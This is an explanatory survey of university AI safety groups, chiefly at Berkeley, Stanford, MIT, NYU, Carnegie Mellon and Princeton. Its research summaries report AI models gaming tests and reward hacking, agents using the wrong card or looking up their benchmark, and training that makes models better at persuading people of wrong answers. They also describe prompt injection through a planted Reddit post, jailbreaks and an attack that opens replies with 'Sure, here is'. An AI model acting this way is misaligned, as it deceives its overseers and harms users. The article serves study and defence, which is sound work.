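# University Research Groups in AI Safety and Alignment

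## What a university AI safety group is

A university AI safety group is made up of one or more professors and their students and staff, who study how to keep AI systems from doing harm. Some groups are a single professor and a few doctoral students. Others have a director, a budget in the tens of millions of dollars and researchers on campuses across a state. Most are in computer science departments, though philosophers, lawyers and psychologists run some. Nonprofit research labs also work on AI safety, as do frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

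AI safety is the broad term for work to prevent harm from AI systems, through law and policy as well as engineering. For a chatbot that teenagers use, this work includes testing before release how it replies to a child who mentions self-harm, monitoring it after release, and deciding whom the company must tell when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It divides the research into risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, control after release, and societal resilience, which means preparing society for the failures that still occur. The agenda made resilience a separate category in 2026 because misuse and malfunctions kept growing despite efforts to prevent them.

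AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. A household robot told to clear a desk might follow the instruction but miss the intention by throwing out a half-written letter. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants robots to learn what matters to people by watching them, because he thinks trying to write those values down would probably lead to disaster. Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots* notes that this is difficult because people do not all have the same values.

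Robustness is how well a system keeps working on unusual or deliberately chosen inputs. For example, an assistant that reads your email might open a message with a hidden instruction to forward your bank statements. A robust assistant would ignore the instruction.

Interpretability is research on what happens inside a trained model and why it gives the outputs it does. If a bank's model turns down a loan and you ask it why, the explanation it generates will be plausible but may have nothing to do with the real cause. An interpretability researcher instead examines the model's internal calculations to find out whether, for example, the applicant's postcode was the deciding factor.

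Scalable oversight is the set of methods that help people check AI work they could not fully judge unaided. For example, a shop owner who cannot read code might have one AI write her accounting software and another point out the lines most likely to be wrong and suggest an invoice to test them on. She then has to trust the second AI. Bengio and Kankanhalli's group considers this a current problem because frontier developers increasingly use AI internally to oversee other AI, and the people in charge may struggle to verify that oversight.

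### How a research university works

The basic unit is the lab, which consists of one professor, called the principal investigator, and the people she raises money to pay. Her job is closer to running a small firm than outsiders tend to expect. She writes funding applications, picks the students, steers the projects and edits the papers. She may not have run an experiment herself for years.

In the United States, a new professor normally starts as an assistant professor on a trial of about six years. Outside scholars then write letters about her work, and committees vote on whether to give her tenure, a permanent post from which the university can dismiss her only for serious cause. If she doesn't get it, she has to leave, usually within a year. British universities have no tenure in this sense. A new lecturer there passes a shorter probation and then holds an ordinary permanent contract.

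The American tenure clock matters a good deal for safety research. An assistant professor needs a visible record soon, so it is risky for her to take on a problem that may need five years to produce results, or that reviewers do not yet recognise as a problem. A tenured colleague can more easily take that risk. A center's name gives little indication of whether its director is junior or tenured. WOSU's *Humanities-focused AI center launches at the University of Cincinnati* (2025) reported that the university's Center for Explainable, Ethical, and Trustworthy AI opened in autumn 2025 under an assistant professor of philosophy, Andre Curtis-Trudel.

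Doctoral students do most of the hands-on research. An American PhD in computing takes five or six years. Students spend the first year or two taking courses alongside their first projects, then pass an examination and do research full-time until they have enough papers for a dissertation (three is common). A British PhD takes three or four years, because students usually arrive with a master's degree and go straight to research. For most students in the field, a grant, a fellowship or teaching work covers the fees and a modest stipend. The UK government launched two AI labs in June 2026 and is giving each £2 million to recruit at least 10 doctoral students, or up to £200,000 a student, according to Eastern Eye's *UK launches two AI research labs with £60m backing*.

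After the PhD, some researchers take a postdoc, a research job on a contract of perhaps one to three years. Postdocs can run a project without much help and often supervise the younger students, but they have the least job security in the group.

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences and less often in journals. The major conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each run once a year. Authors submit a paper of around ten pages, anonymous reviewers score it, and the organisers reject most submissions. Authors usually post the paper online before the decision, so others can read it right away and acceptance serves mostly as a credential. Students need that credential for their next job, so they have a strong reason to prefer projects that fit in a year.

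Professors are formally free to choose what they study, but funders and reviewers have a large say, as do students, the best of whom can choose among supervisors. In the UK, for example, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, offered up to £40 million for what was then a single lab. It asked for research in areas that commercial labs do not pursue because the work is too early or too risky, according to *Coordinated call* from C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge. Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, chaired the panel to judge the applications, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*. One argument for this choice is that someone inside a frontier lab knows what frontier labs are neglecting, but it also gave a company executive a say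 in which alternative to the companies got public money.

Some funders also help run the groups they fund. Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence has $7 million over three years from a research institute at Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-safety organisation. Campus Technology's *Research Hub to Explore Safety and Equity in AI* (2022) reported that the institute and the university would jointly lead the centre's research and operations.

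### Four forms of group

The simplest form is one professor's lab, such as Jakob Foerster's at Oxford, which works on AI in general. A lab like this can start and change direction quickly, but it depends on one person, so if the professor moves to a company, the students need a new supervisor. Much safety research happens at this scale, in groups without "safety" in their names. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, lists projects under the names of individual academics. For example, Marios Kogias and Hamed Haddadi of Imperial College London have one on running AI models in a confidential and certified way.

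A centre joins several professors under one name, with its own staff and budget, and its size can vary widely. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell launched in 2016, is the example most people in the field would give. It began with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years. The University of Cincinnati's centre, inside the philosophy department, has nearly $500,000 from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, and $165,000 from its own college, according to the university's *Humanities focused AI center launches at UC* (2025).

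Several universities can also share an institute. Foerster's lab is becoming part of one that he leads, the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), which will combine the labs of its lead academics at Oxford, Imperial and University College London (UCL) (University of Oxford, 2026). BOLD is one of the two UK labs from June 2026, which share up to £60 million according to UKRI, the national research funding agency. BOLD's subject is more efficient AI, so it is not a safety group, though Oxford counts safety among the strengths that won it the award. Mila in Montreal, which links the Université de Montréal and McGill University, is also a shared institute and does more work on safety.

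When a government sets up a network, the researchers stay at their own institutions and the state supplies the name, some of the money and perhaps the computers. At the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, for example, more than 80 researchers will work from their home institutions on the state's shared supercomputers, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director* (2026). Such a network can grow very fast because it hires hardly anyone, but its headcount may include researchers whose daily work has not changed.

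Many university AI institutes are not safety groups. TechCentral.ie's *AI engineers and researchers to advance discovery across humanities and the sciences* described the launch of one at University College Dublin, where a team of engineers helps doctors, climate scientists and historians use AI. Its director also wants to look critically at the technology's effects, but that is secondary to the team's service. A useful test is whether preventing harm from AI is a group's research question or a condition on some other project.

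### Companies and nonprofits

Similar people do similar-looking research in all three settings, and they often write papers together. The settings differ in the terms on which these people work.

| | University group | Frontier lab | Nonprofit lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Governments, foundations, donors, companies, the university | Investors and customers | Foundations and donors, sometimes governments |
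| Who owns results | Usually the university for patents; authors for papers | The company | The nonprofit, within the terms of its grants |
| Who may publish | The researchers | Whoever the company approves | Whoever the nonprofit's leaders approve |
| How long people stay | PhD students three to six years, postdocs one to three, tenured professors for decades | Until either side ends the job | Often as long as the current funding |

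The same foundations fund university groups and nonprofits, so the two are closer in funding than the table suggests. Universities hire more slowly and have teaching duties, but Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), which explains the first Berkeley grant, gives one reason to fund them: an academic centre could establish AI safety as a research field and make it easier for researchers to learn about it and work on it. A nonprofit can do excellent research, but it cannot award a PhD, and an undergraduate choosing courses will probably never hear of it.

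A nonprofit can hire experienced engineers and have them all work toward one goal. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who built up Mila, took this route when he launched LawZero, which aims to develop AI systems that put safety and truthfulness ahead of autonomy, according to Campus Technology. People often move between these kinds of organizations, and many belong to more than one at once. The Singapore agenda still lists Bengio under Mila, while LawZero has its own contributor, and another contributor lists both a nonprofit and Oxford.

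Ownership of results rarely causes trouble in practice, since most safety results are papers and code that the authors give away. The main difference between university and company groups is permission to publish. A professor can immediately publish a finding that embarrasses a company, while an employee of that company could publish it only with approval, if at all.

That freedom shrinks once the professor needs something from the company. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, write that academic partnerships with AI companies typically give researchers tightly limited access and require the company's approval to publish. They say this in passing and give no count. The same study found 383 safety and reliability papers from five companies and 795 from six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. These counts leave out research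 the companies chose not to release, and Strauss and colleagues argue that companies increasingly keep findings internal. They also found that only the academics now study ethics and bias, which, if it holds up, is a fairly direct argument for having university groups.

The decades in the table can mislead about length of stay, because a professor's job may be permanent while the group's funding is not. C2D3's *UKRI Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC): Fundamental AI Research Lab* describes a UK competition whose first grant lasted only 18 months. It covered up to £7.5 million in full costs, of which the funder would pay at most 80%. Up to £32 million more, to extend the programme to six years, depended on passing a review. Someone who joins a group like that a year into the first grant has reason to ask what happens if it fails the review.

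### From 2016 to 2026

*Could artificial intelligence help humanity?* (Khan, 2016) reported that Berkeley announced its centre in the last days of August 2016 and that the University of Southern California launched one on AI for social problems a day later. Northwestern's followed in February 2022 and Cincinnati's in the autumn of 2025. The pace picked up in January 2026, when New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the state's public university system, backed by a $30 million gift. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) calls it the first independent AI research centre at any American public university, though Berkeley is also public and had opened its centre more than nine years earlier. In February the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, which is not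 a university, set up a Centre for AI Security and Safety, covering both deliberate attacks (security) and unintended harm (safety). The Oxford and UCL labs came in June and the Dublin institute in October. By November Hochul had turned the Binghamton project into the statewide network, whose researchers will test AI systems independently of the companies that make them, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*.

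### What to find out about a group

Someone thinking of joining a group should first find out whether the supervisor has tenure, whether she also works for a company, how many years of pay she can promise in writing, and what her former students do now. Each of these matters more than the group's fame. It also helps to ask whether students can get access to the models and computing power their projects need, because many good proposals fail without them.

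To work out what a grant would change, a funder needs to know how much of it the university would keep, who would be hired, and whether that person would otherwise do the same work elsewhere. A famous professor may already have more funding than they have time to use, in which case another grant mostly saves a different funder money.

Anyone starting a group needs to know, preferably before announcing it, what the university itself will commit, above all permanent posts, and who will pay for the group in the year after its first grant runs out.

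People who judge these groups, such as university reviewers, journalists or officials seeking advice, have the hardest job, because announcements are easy to find but results take years. They need to know which findings depended on the group and which its members would have produced anyway, whether other researchers have checked or used those findings, and who could have blocked a paper's publication.

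## Centres at Berkeley and Stanford

Berkeley and Stanford have three main centres in this field. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell has led since 2016, aims to redesign AI so that machines defer to people. The Stanford Center for AI Safety grew out of research on aircraft and seeks guarantees about how particular machines will behave. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models mostly evaluates models that companies have already released. The similarly named Center for AI Safety is a separate nonprofit in San Francisco, directed by Dan Hendrycks, who did his doctorate at Berkeley.

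### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Most AI systems maximise something, such as clicks, money or the number of correct predictions. Because Russell has doubts about writing human values down, CHAI wants to build AI on a different principle, which CHAI's *Our Research* calls "provably beneficial". Russell (2023) writes in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* that "provably" means it must be possible to prove that a system will work in unexpected situations as well as expected ones.

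CHAI's main idea is the assistance game, a mathematical model with two players, a person and a machine. Both are trying to get the person what she wants, but only she knows what that is, so the machine has to work it out from what she says and does.

CHAI researchers showed in a paper on the "off-switch game" that a robot can have a reason to let someone switch it off if it is unsure what they want. A similar calculation can give a robot a reason to ask before acting. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that you want tea and a 40% chance that you want coffee. You gain 10 points from the right drink, lose 10 from the wrong one, and lose 1 if the robot asks. If the robot just makes tea, your expected score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it asks first, your expected score is 10 − 1 = 9, so it asks. Once it is more than 95% sure that you want tea, making tea has the higher expected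 score, and it stops asking.

The robot defers only because it is uncertain about what you want. To learn that from what you do, it needs some assumption about how the two are related, and people are tired, inconsistent and sometimes wrong about what they want. If the assumption is bad, the robot can become confident about the wrong drink and stop deferring. A proof about an assistance game is therefore only as reliable as its model of the person. The games are also hard to solve at any realistic size, and Cassidy Laidlaw, a doctoral student at CHAI, works on that problem.

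Assistance games were one of five research lines in the 2022–23 report. Another was recommender systems, the software that decides what people see on social media. Russell thinks these systems already cause preventable harm. CHAI researchers also looked for ways to break existing systems, and beat superhuman Go programs with a strategy that would not fool a human player. The other two lines were cooperation among several agents and AI's effects on society.

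More recent work is closely related to the tea problem. Khanh Nguyen, Benjamin Plaut and two colleagues built a public benchmark for "learning to yield and request control", in which an agent has to decide when to act alone and when to hand over to an expert. In an earlier paper, the same four asked whether getting help when unsure could stop an agent from pursuing a goal that fitted its training but no longer fits. CHAI sums up their answer as "mostly yes", with substantial weaknesses in the current methods. Some students work directly on chatbots. Rachel Freedman and a visiting master's student, Henry Papadatos, found a way to reduce a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

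CHAI belongs to Berkeley's computer science department and is part of the Berkeley AI Research lab, a much larger group that works on all kinds of AI. This gives CHAI's students colleagues in robotics and language research. It also makes it hard to say exactly who belongs to CHAI, because many of its students have a second supervisor who isn't a safety researcher.

CHAI's *Our People* lists ten faculty members, four of whom work at Cornell, Michigan or Princeton. Mark Nitzberg, the executive director, also handles outreach for the larger lab. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, employs Russell's assistant. CHAI also has seven research fellows, most of them postdocs, and at least 20 graduate students.

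Those numbers need some caution because parts of the list are years out of date. The biography of Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist, still describes her July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming. But the list also includes Karim Abdel Sadek, a doctoral student who started in autumn 2025, so CHAI was still taking people then.

The centre's output is even harder to pin down. CHAI's students published 32 papers between May 2022 and April 2023, a year in which the centre added three postdocs and two graduate students. That total may include duplicates, since CHAI's progress report for that year lists the Go paper twice under Russell's name, once as a preprint and once as a conference paper. CHAI does not appear to have published a newer report, perhaps only because nobody has had time to write one. Prospective applicants may want to ask for a current list of students and papers.

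CHAI still holds its yearly workshop. It invited about 250 people to the tenth, held on 4–7 June 2026 at a conference centre on the California coast (*10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*, 2026). Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. Poster topics included provably beneficial AI, formal verification, chatbot guardrails and governance, a much broader range than CHAI's own agenda. An accepted poster guaranteed its presenter a place, so the call for posters is worth following for students who don't yet know anyone in the field.

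### Other safety labs at Berkeley

Several Berkeley professors run safety research wholly or partly outside CHAI. Anca Dragan's InterACT Lab studies how robots should act around people, though she went to Google DeepMind to lead safety work. Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician and computer scientist, runs a group that tries to understand and test language models, and Dawn Song studies attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Sanjit Seshia applies formal verification to systems that learn, and Nika Haghtalab uses game theory to study learning. Seshia and Haghtalab each co-supervise a student with Russell.

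People in the field also use "Berkeley" to mean the city, where several nonprofits have their offices. Owain Evans, for example, is a CHAI affiliate who leads his own research group there.

### The Stanford Center for AI Safety

Two of this centre's three co-directors, Grace Gao and Mykel Kochenderfer, are professors of aeronautics and astronautics. The third, Clark Barrett, is a computer scientist who works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system obeys a rule for every input in some range. Ordinary tests check only a sample of the inputs. That may be enough for a chatbot, but aviation regulators expect much more. The centre's founding interest is how to handle neural networks in aircraft, given that nobody wrote the rules those networks follow.

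In 2017, Barrett, Kochenderfer, the Stanford computer scientist David Dill and two colleagues introduced Reluplex, a method for proving properties of neural networks. They applied it to small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 units, and each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one. Reluplex treats the network as a set of linear equations and leaves most units undecided, considering a unit's two cases separately only when the answer depends on it. The team used it to prove, for example, that a network would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

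The result is beautiful, but it is a long way from a modern language model, which has billions of parameters. There is also no formal rule to prove for most of what people worry about, such as bad advice to a depressed teenager.

The centre has responded by widening its agenda. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) sets out five research areas:

- autonomous and safety-critical systems, such as self-driving cars, surgical robots and power grids
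- verification, testing and certification
- the safety of large language models and other generative AI
- human oversight of AI, including interpretability
- governance and policy

For the teenager, the relevant person is Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist who helped develop tests of how language models handle mental health.

The centre reports 16 or more affiliated professors across seven departments, eight postdocs and visiting scholars, and over 30 graduate students. These figures come from a brochure for companies that might pay a yearly fee to join, so the centre has reason to count generously. Some affiliates' work is only loosely related to safety. Charles Eesley studies misinformation on digital platforms, and much of Azalia Mirhoseini's work is on chip design, though she once worked on the reliability of Anthropic's models. The number of affiliates now supervising a safety dissertation would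 be a more useful figure for prospective students.

Compared with the other two centres, this one is strongest in teaching. Its faculty teach 13 courses that it counts as relevant. Seven have an aerospace course code, which reflects the centre's origins more clearly than its list of research areas does. The natural starting point is CS120, Introduction to AI Safety, which Max Lamparth teaches in the autumn. Sydney Katz's winter course on validating safety-critical systems is closest to the centre's original agenda. A changing group of professors teaches a spring seminar on AI safety. The other courses include robotics, navigation and decision-making under uncertainty, which students might not think of as safety courses.

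### The Center for Research on Foundation Models

Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, leads the Center for Research on Foundation Models, which opened in 2021 inside Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. That year its researchers introduced the term "foundation model" for a model trained on a broad range of data that people can adapt to many tasks, such as a language model that drafts letters, sorts complaints and writes code. The word "foundation" reflects the fact that a flaw in the model can turn up in everything people build on it. Some critics thought the term flattered the companies that make these models, because it implies the models are solid, but it came into wide use.

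The centre's best-known product is HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). Before its release in 2022, each company chose its own tests, which made models very hard to compare. The HELM team found that the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of its 16 core scenarios. The team raised that to 96% by testing 30 models itself.

HELM scores a model on scenarios, such as answering questions about a passage of text. For each scenario, it takes up to 1,000 test questions and puts five worked examples in front of each one, so that every model gets the same help. It then measures accuracy and, where they apply, six other things. One is calibration; a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. For robustness, HELM adds typing errors and similar changes to the questions and counts the worst result. It tests fairness in a similar way, with changes such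 as rewriting a question in a different dialect. The other measures are bias, toxic language and efficiency.

The last step is to combine the results from all the scenarios. The centre originally used the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on each scenario, averaged over all scenarios. Suppose model A scores 90 and 60 on two scenarios, B scores 89 and 80, and C scores 50 on both. A beats both rivals on the first scenario and one of the two on the second, so its win rate is 0.75. B's is also 0.75, although its average score is 84.5 and A's is 75. The method counts a narrow win the same as a large one, and adding a new model can change every model's win rate. The centre's 2025 leaderboard of general capabilities uses average scores instead.

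HELM has since become a family of tests. Stanford HAI, the centre's parent institute, reports that in 2024–25 the centre evaluated 48 vision-language models on 35 datasets, 17 audio models on 20, and 78 language models on five safety datasets. One of the safety datasets includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, so a model cannot get a perfect score by refusing everything. The prompts and the models' answers are public, so outsiders can check the scores. The tests are mostly short exchanges, so they are weak evidence of what an AI agent will do when it works alone for hours with access to a company's files.

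The centre's other measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, grades companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving a point for each thing a company discloses. In the first edition, in 2023, 32 indicators covered what went into the model (such as data, labour and energy), 33 covered the model itself, and 35 covered how the company distributed it and what happened to users. Two researchers independently scored each company from public documents, settled their differences and let the company contest the result.

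| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode (Hugging Face and ServiceNow), 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

Companies did open up somewhat in 2024 and then close again, but the editions aren't directly comparable. For the second, the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and 14 of the 19 they approached agreed, so the average left out the companies least willing to cooperate. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75, while OpenAI went from 48 to 49. For the third, the team revised the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The spread of scores is more informative than the average. IBM's 95 makes it hard for the others to argue that a business can't disclose this much.

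The index measures only disclosure, so a company could in principle score well by describing poor safety work in detail. The centre also now has a stake in the results, because it launched Marin, an open project to build foundation models in public, and Marin appears both on HELM and in the index. The public scoring makes cheating unlikely, but an outside body should probably grade Marin.

### Choosing between them

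CHAI suits students who want to know what a safe AI would look like in theory. The Stanford safety centre suits those interested in a particular machine, and the foundation models centre suits those who want to work on this year's models and don't mind that the results may be out of date by next year.

CHAI's distance from current models is partly a matter of conviction. In February 2026 Russell told an audience in New Delhi that training language models on vast amounts of text is "intrinsically unsafe" and that papering over the problem would not fix it, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). If he is right, the other two centres are spending a good deal of effort measuring and patching the wrong kind of system. But companies seem more likely to keep building language models anyway, in which case CHAI's theory will matter only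 as far as someone can apply it to them, and the student papers on chatbots are in effect a hedge against their director's view.

CHAI is also the centre most dependent on one person. Russell mentors at least five of its seven research fellows and is president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (NDTV, *ज्यादातर AI कंपनियों के CEO कहते हैं*, 2026). He received his doctorate in 1986, so a funder planning a ten-year grant would need to consider who would run CHAI after him.

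Liang is nearly as central to the foundation models centre, though Rishi Bommasani led much of the work on the transparency index as a doctoral student, and other people can rerun HELM from its published code. The centre's parent institute said in its 2024–25 report that it would merge with Stanford Data Science the following year. The Stanford safety centre could lose any one of its co-directors and carry on, but this comes with a looser agenda, and an applicant there is in effect choosing a supervisor.

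## Labs at MIT, NYU and other United States universities

Most American universities have nothing on the scale of the Berkeley and Stanford centres. Their safety work happens in the labs of individual professors, some of which have names and websites. Sam Bowman, who studies language models, started a named lab at New York University (NYU) in 2022. In the introductory post on NYU's site, he wrote that university labs "are mostly just labels for clusters of people". Students and funders can learn from the label which problems those people have agreed to work on, but the lab does not employ them, and its name can stay on a website long after they have moved.

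### The Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an associate professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did his doctorate under Stuart Russell at Berkeley, where he was the lead author of the off-switch paper. According to his page, his group interprets and evaluates the internals of AI systems, studies how they can learn from human feedback, and designs the social structures needed to oversee them.

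One of the group's 2025 papers builds on the theory of assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell worked on at Berkeley. In an ordinary assistance game, the machine starts with a list of things the person might want, such as tea or coffee. Ma, Qu, Bobu and Hadfield-Menell removed the list, so the person can want anything she can put into words. Their program uses a language model to suggest possible goals during a conversation. It then simulates users with each of those goals, compares what they would probably say with what the person said, and favours the goals that fit best. The researchers tested it on simulated grocery shopping and household tasks. The weak point is still the model of the person, which now depends on the language model's predictions of how people talk.

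Most of the group's recent work is about models that companies have already released. In 2025 Che, Casper and colleagues tested methods of "unlearning", or training a model to lose dangerous knowledge. They tried five attacks that change only what a user types and six that alter the model itself, as anyone can do with an open-weight model. The best unlearning methods appeared to work, but the knowledge returned within 16 steps of further training. The attacks that altered the model also gave a cautious estimate of how well new typed attacks would work, which could help evaluators.

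Stephen Casper, the second author, was a doctoral student in the group. The Algorithmic Alignment Group's *Research* lists 31 papers from 2022 to 2025, and he is an author of 20 of them, including six of the eight from 2025. He is now an assistant professor at Harvard's Kennedy School of government (Berkman Klein Center's *Stephen Casper*). Many of those papers have many authors from elsewhere, so the number overstates how much of the work happened at MIT. Still, an applicant who admires the group's record on auditing and open-weight models may want to ask who there now works on those subjects.

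### The MIT AI Risk Initiative

Casper also helped write the first paper from a very different group, the MIT AI Risk Initiative. The initiative is part of FutureTech, which Neil Thompson directs and which studies the technical and economic foundations of computing. Its main product is the AI Risk Repository, a public database. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) introduced the database in *The AI Risk Repository* because researchers, companies and officials were using the same words for different risks.

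For *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) searched for published lists of AI risks and collected every entry. They labelled each risk by whether a person or an AI system causes it, whether it is caused on purpose, and whether it arises before or after the system's release. They also sorted the risks into seven subjects, such as misinformation and privacy. For example, a chatbot that accidentally reveals a patient's diagnosis would count as an unintentional harm caused by an AI system after release, under privacy. The first version held 777 risks from 43 lists, and by March 2026 the repository held 1,725 from 74.

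The size of the database is a poor measure of how dangerous AI is, since a risk that appears in ten lists adds ten entries. To rank the risks, the same group ran three rounds of a Delphi study in late 2025, a method in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes, and five of the 24 even with reasonable precautions, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those five are dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

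These figures are less alarming than they first look. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large. Most of the experts specialise in AI risk, and people who think the risks are small seldom choose that job. The 24 risks also overlap, and the researchers warn against adding up the probabilities (MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026)). The ranking is probably more useful than the percentages.

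The initiative also tracks more than 1,400 AI incidents. Its researchers have worked with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) to sort over 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents by the risks they cover, as CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports.

Keeping a database up to date is a poor job for doctoral students, who need to publish papers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page lists a core team of eight researchers and engineers, several of them trained in psychology and some based at the University of Queensland in Australia. Undergraduates and visiting fellows help them. The initiative is therefore one of the few places at a leading technical university where someone without a computing degree can work on AI risk full-time.

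### The Alignment Research Group at NYU

Bowman began with about a dozen researchers and a plan to work on scalable oversight. One method was "sandwiching", in which researchers pick a task on which an AI model knows more than the people using it but less than experts. They might ask people with no medical training to answer medical questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot, and have doctors mark the answers. If the untrained people learn to get reliable answers out of the chatbot, the same technique may help when no expert is available. The group later ran experiments on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge.

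Its members also studied how oversight fails. Developers usually train chatbots by rewarding answers that people rate highly. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, including Bowman and the NYU computer scientist He He, tested how this training affects people's judgement. Volunteers had a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers were right. The training made the model no better at the tasks but better at convincing the volunteers, who approved wrong answers more often, by 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on a programming task.

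He He now wants to supervise projects on monitoring AI agents and on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure (MATS's *He He*; MATS is a programme that pairs newcomers with safety researchers). A model that hacks its reward may still write out plausible reasoning that can fool anyone who reads it. In 2025 she and her colleagues developed a way to detect this by cutting the model's reasoning short at various points and making it answer at once. Suppose an honest model scores 10% with a quarter of its usual reasoning, 40% with half and 90% with all of it. A model that found the answer key in its instructions would score 90% at every point, and its high early scores would be a sign of cheating. In maths, this method caught cheating over 65% better than a large AI monitor that read the reasoning. It only works when cheating takes less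 effort than solving the problem, so an elaborate cheat could go undetected.

Her MATS profile also lists *ImpossibleBench* as a representative paper, though it comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic. *ImpossibleBench* changes the tests in programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by cheating, so the pass rate shows how often it cheats. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one set.

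Sources disagree about who leads the NYU group in 2026. When Microsoft gave the group $25,000 in July, NYU (2026) named three leaders: Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren. But Bowman works at Anthropic on long-term leave from the university, and says that he led the group from 2022 to 2024 (Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman*). His account is probably more reliable. Ren's research is mostly about making machine learning more human-like, according to NYU Center for Data Science's *Mengye Ren*. In practice, a student who wants to work on oversight at NYU would therefore apply to He He.

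In July 2026, the NYU Center for Data Science's *PhD Students* page listed three students under He He, two under Ren and none under Bowman. The page leaves out students in the computer science department, and some of the five may not work on safety, so it gives only a rough idea of the group's size.

### Other labs by subject

The best-known American lab working on robustness and security is probably Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson's at Carnegie Mellon. Kolter is also on OpenAI's board, and the university has a separate centre for conceptual work, CoRe Safe AI. In 2025 their student Andy Zou and colleagues reported on a public contest to make AI agents break their rules. Contestants sent 1.8 million attacks to 22 agents, and over 60,000 worked, or about one in 30. But an attacker can keep trying, and nearly all the agents took most of the forbidden actions within 10 to 100 attempts.

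Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois tested AI agents as attackers. Its benchmark, CVE-Bench, contains 40 serious security flaws from real web applications, and in early 2025 the best agents could exploit up to 13% of them. Later models are much better at this, so the figure is mainly useful as a baseline. At the University of Maryland, Tom Goldstein worked with Micah Goldblum of Columbia and others on ways to attack AI agents without technical skill. They planted a post on Reddit that matched a shopper's request and linked to a fake shop. A commercial AI agent followed the link and gave the shop the user's credit card number. Muhao Chen's lab at the University of California, Davis, also works on security, including "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules (Future of Life Institute's *Muhao Chen*).

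David Bau's lab at Northeastern is a natural first choice for interpretability. In 2025 Sheridan Feucht, Bau and two colleagues found that some components of a language model copy fragments of words, while others copy whole words by meaning. When they switched off the first kind, the model paraphrased passages it would otherwise have repeated exactly. An experiment like this can show that a component causes a behaviour, which observation alone cannot do.

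At Harvard, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, who have also worked at Google, and their students Kenneth Li and Yida Chen trained models with about a billion parameters on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. The models that had seen more toxic text produced more of it at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly inside, which made it easier to remove. The result casts doubt on companies' heavy filtering of training data, though it might not hold for larger models.

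Princeton does a lot of work on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training, even when the new data is harmless. Xiangyu Qi, Peter Henderson and colleagues explained why in a paper that won an award in 2025. Safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply, such as "I can't help with that". If fine-tuning changes those words, or an attacker gets the reply to start with "Sure, here is", the model continues as if it had never had safety training. To fix this, the team trained models on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and limited how much later fine-tuning could change the opening words.

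Arvind Narayanan's group at Princeton also tests agents. In 2025 it ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. When the researchers read the logs, they found behavior that a success rate alone would have hidden. Some agents had searched online for the benchmark, and others had used the wrong credit card to book a flight.

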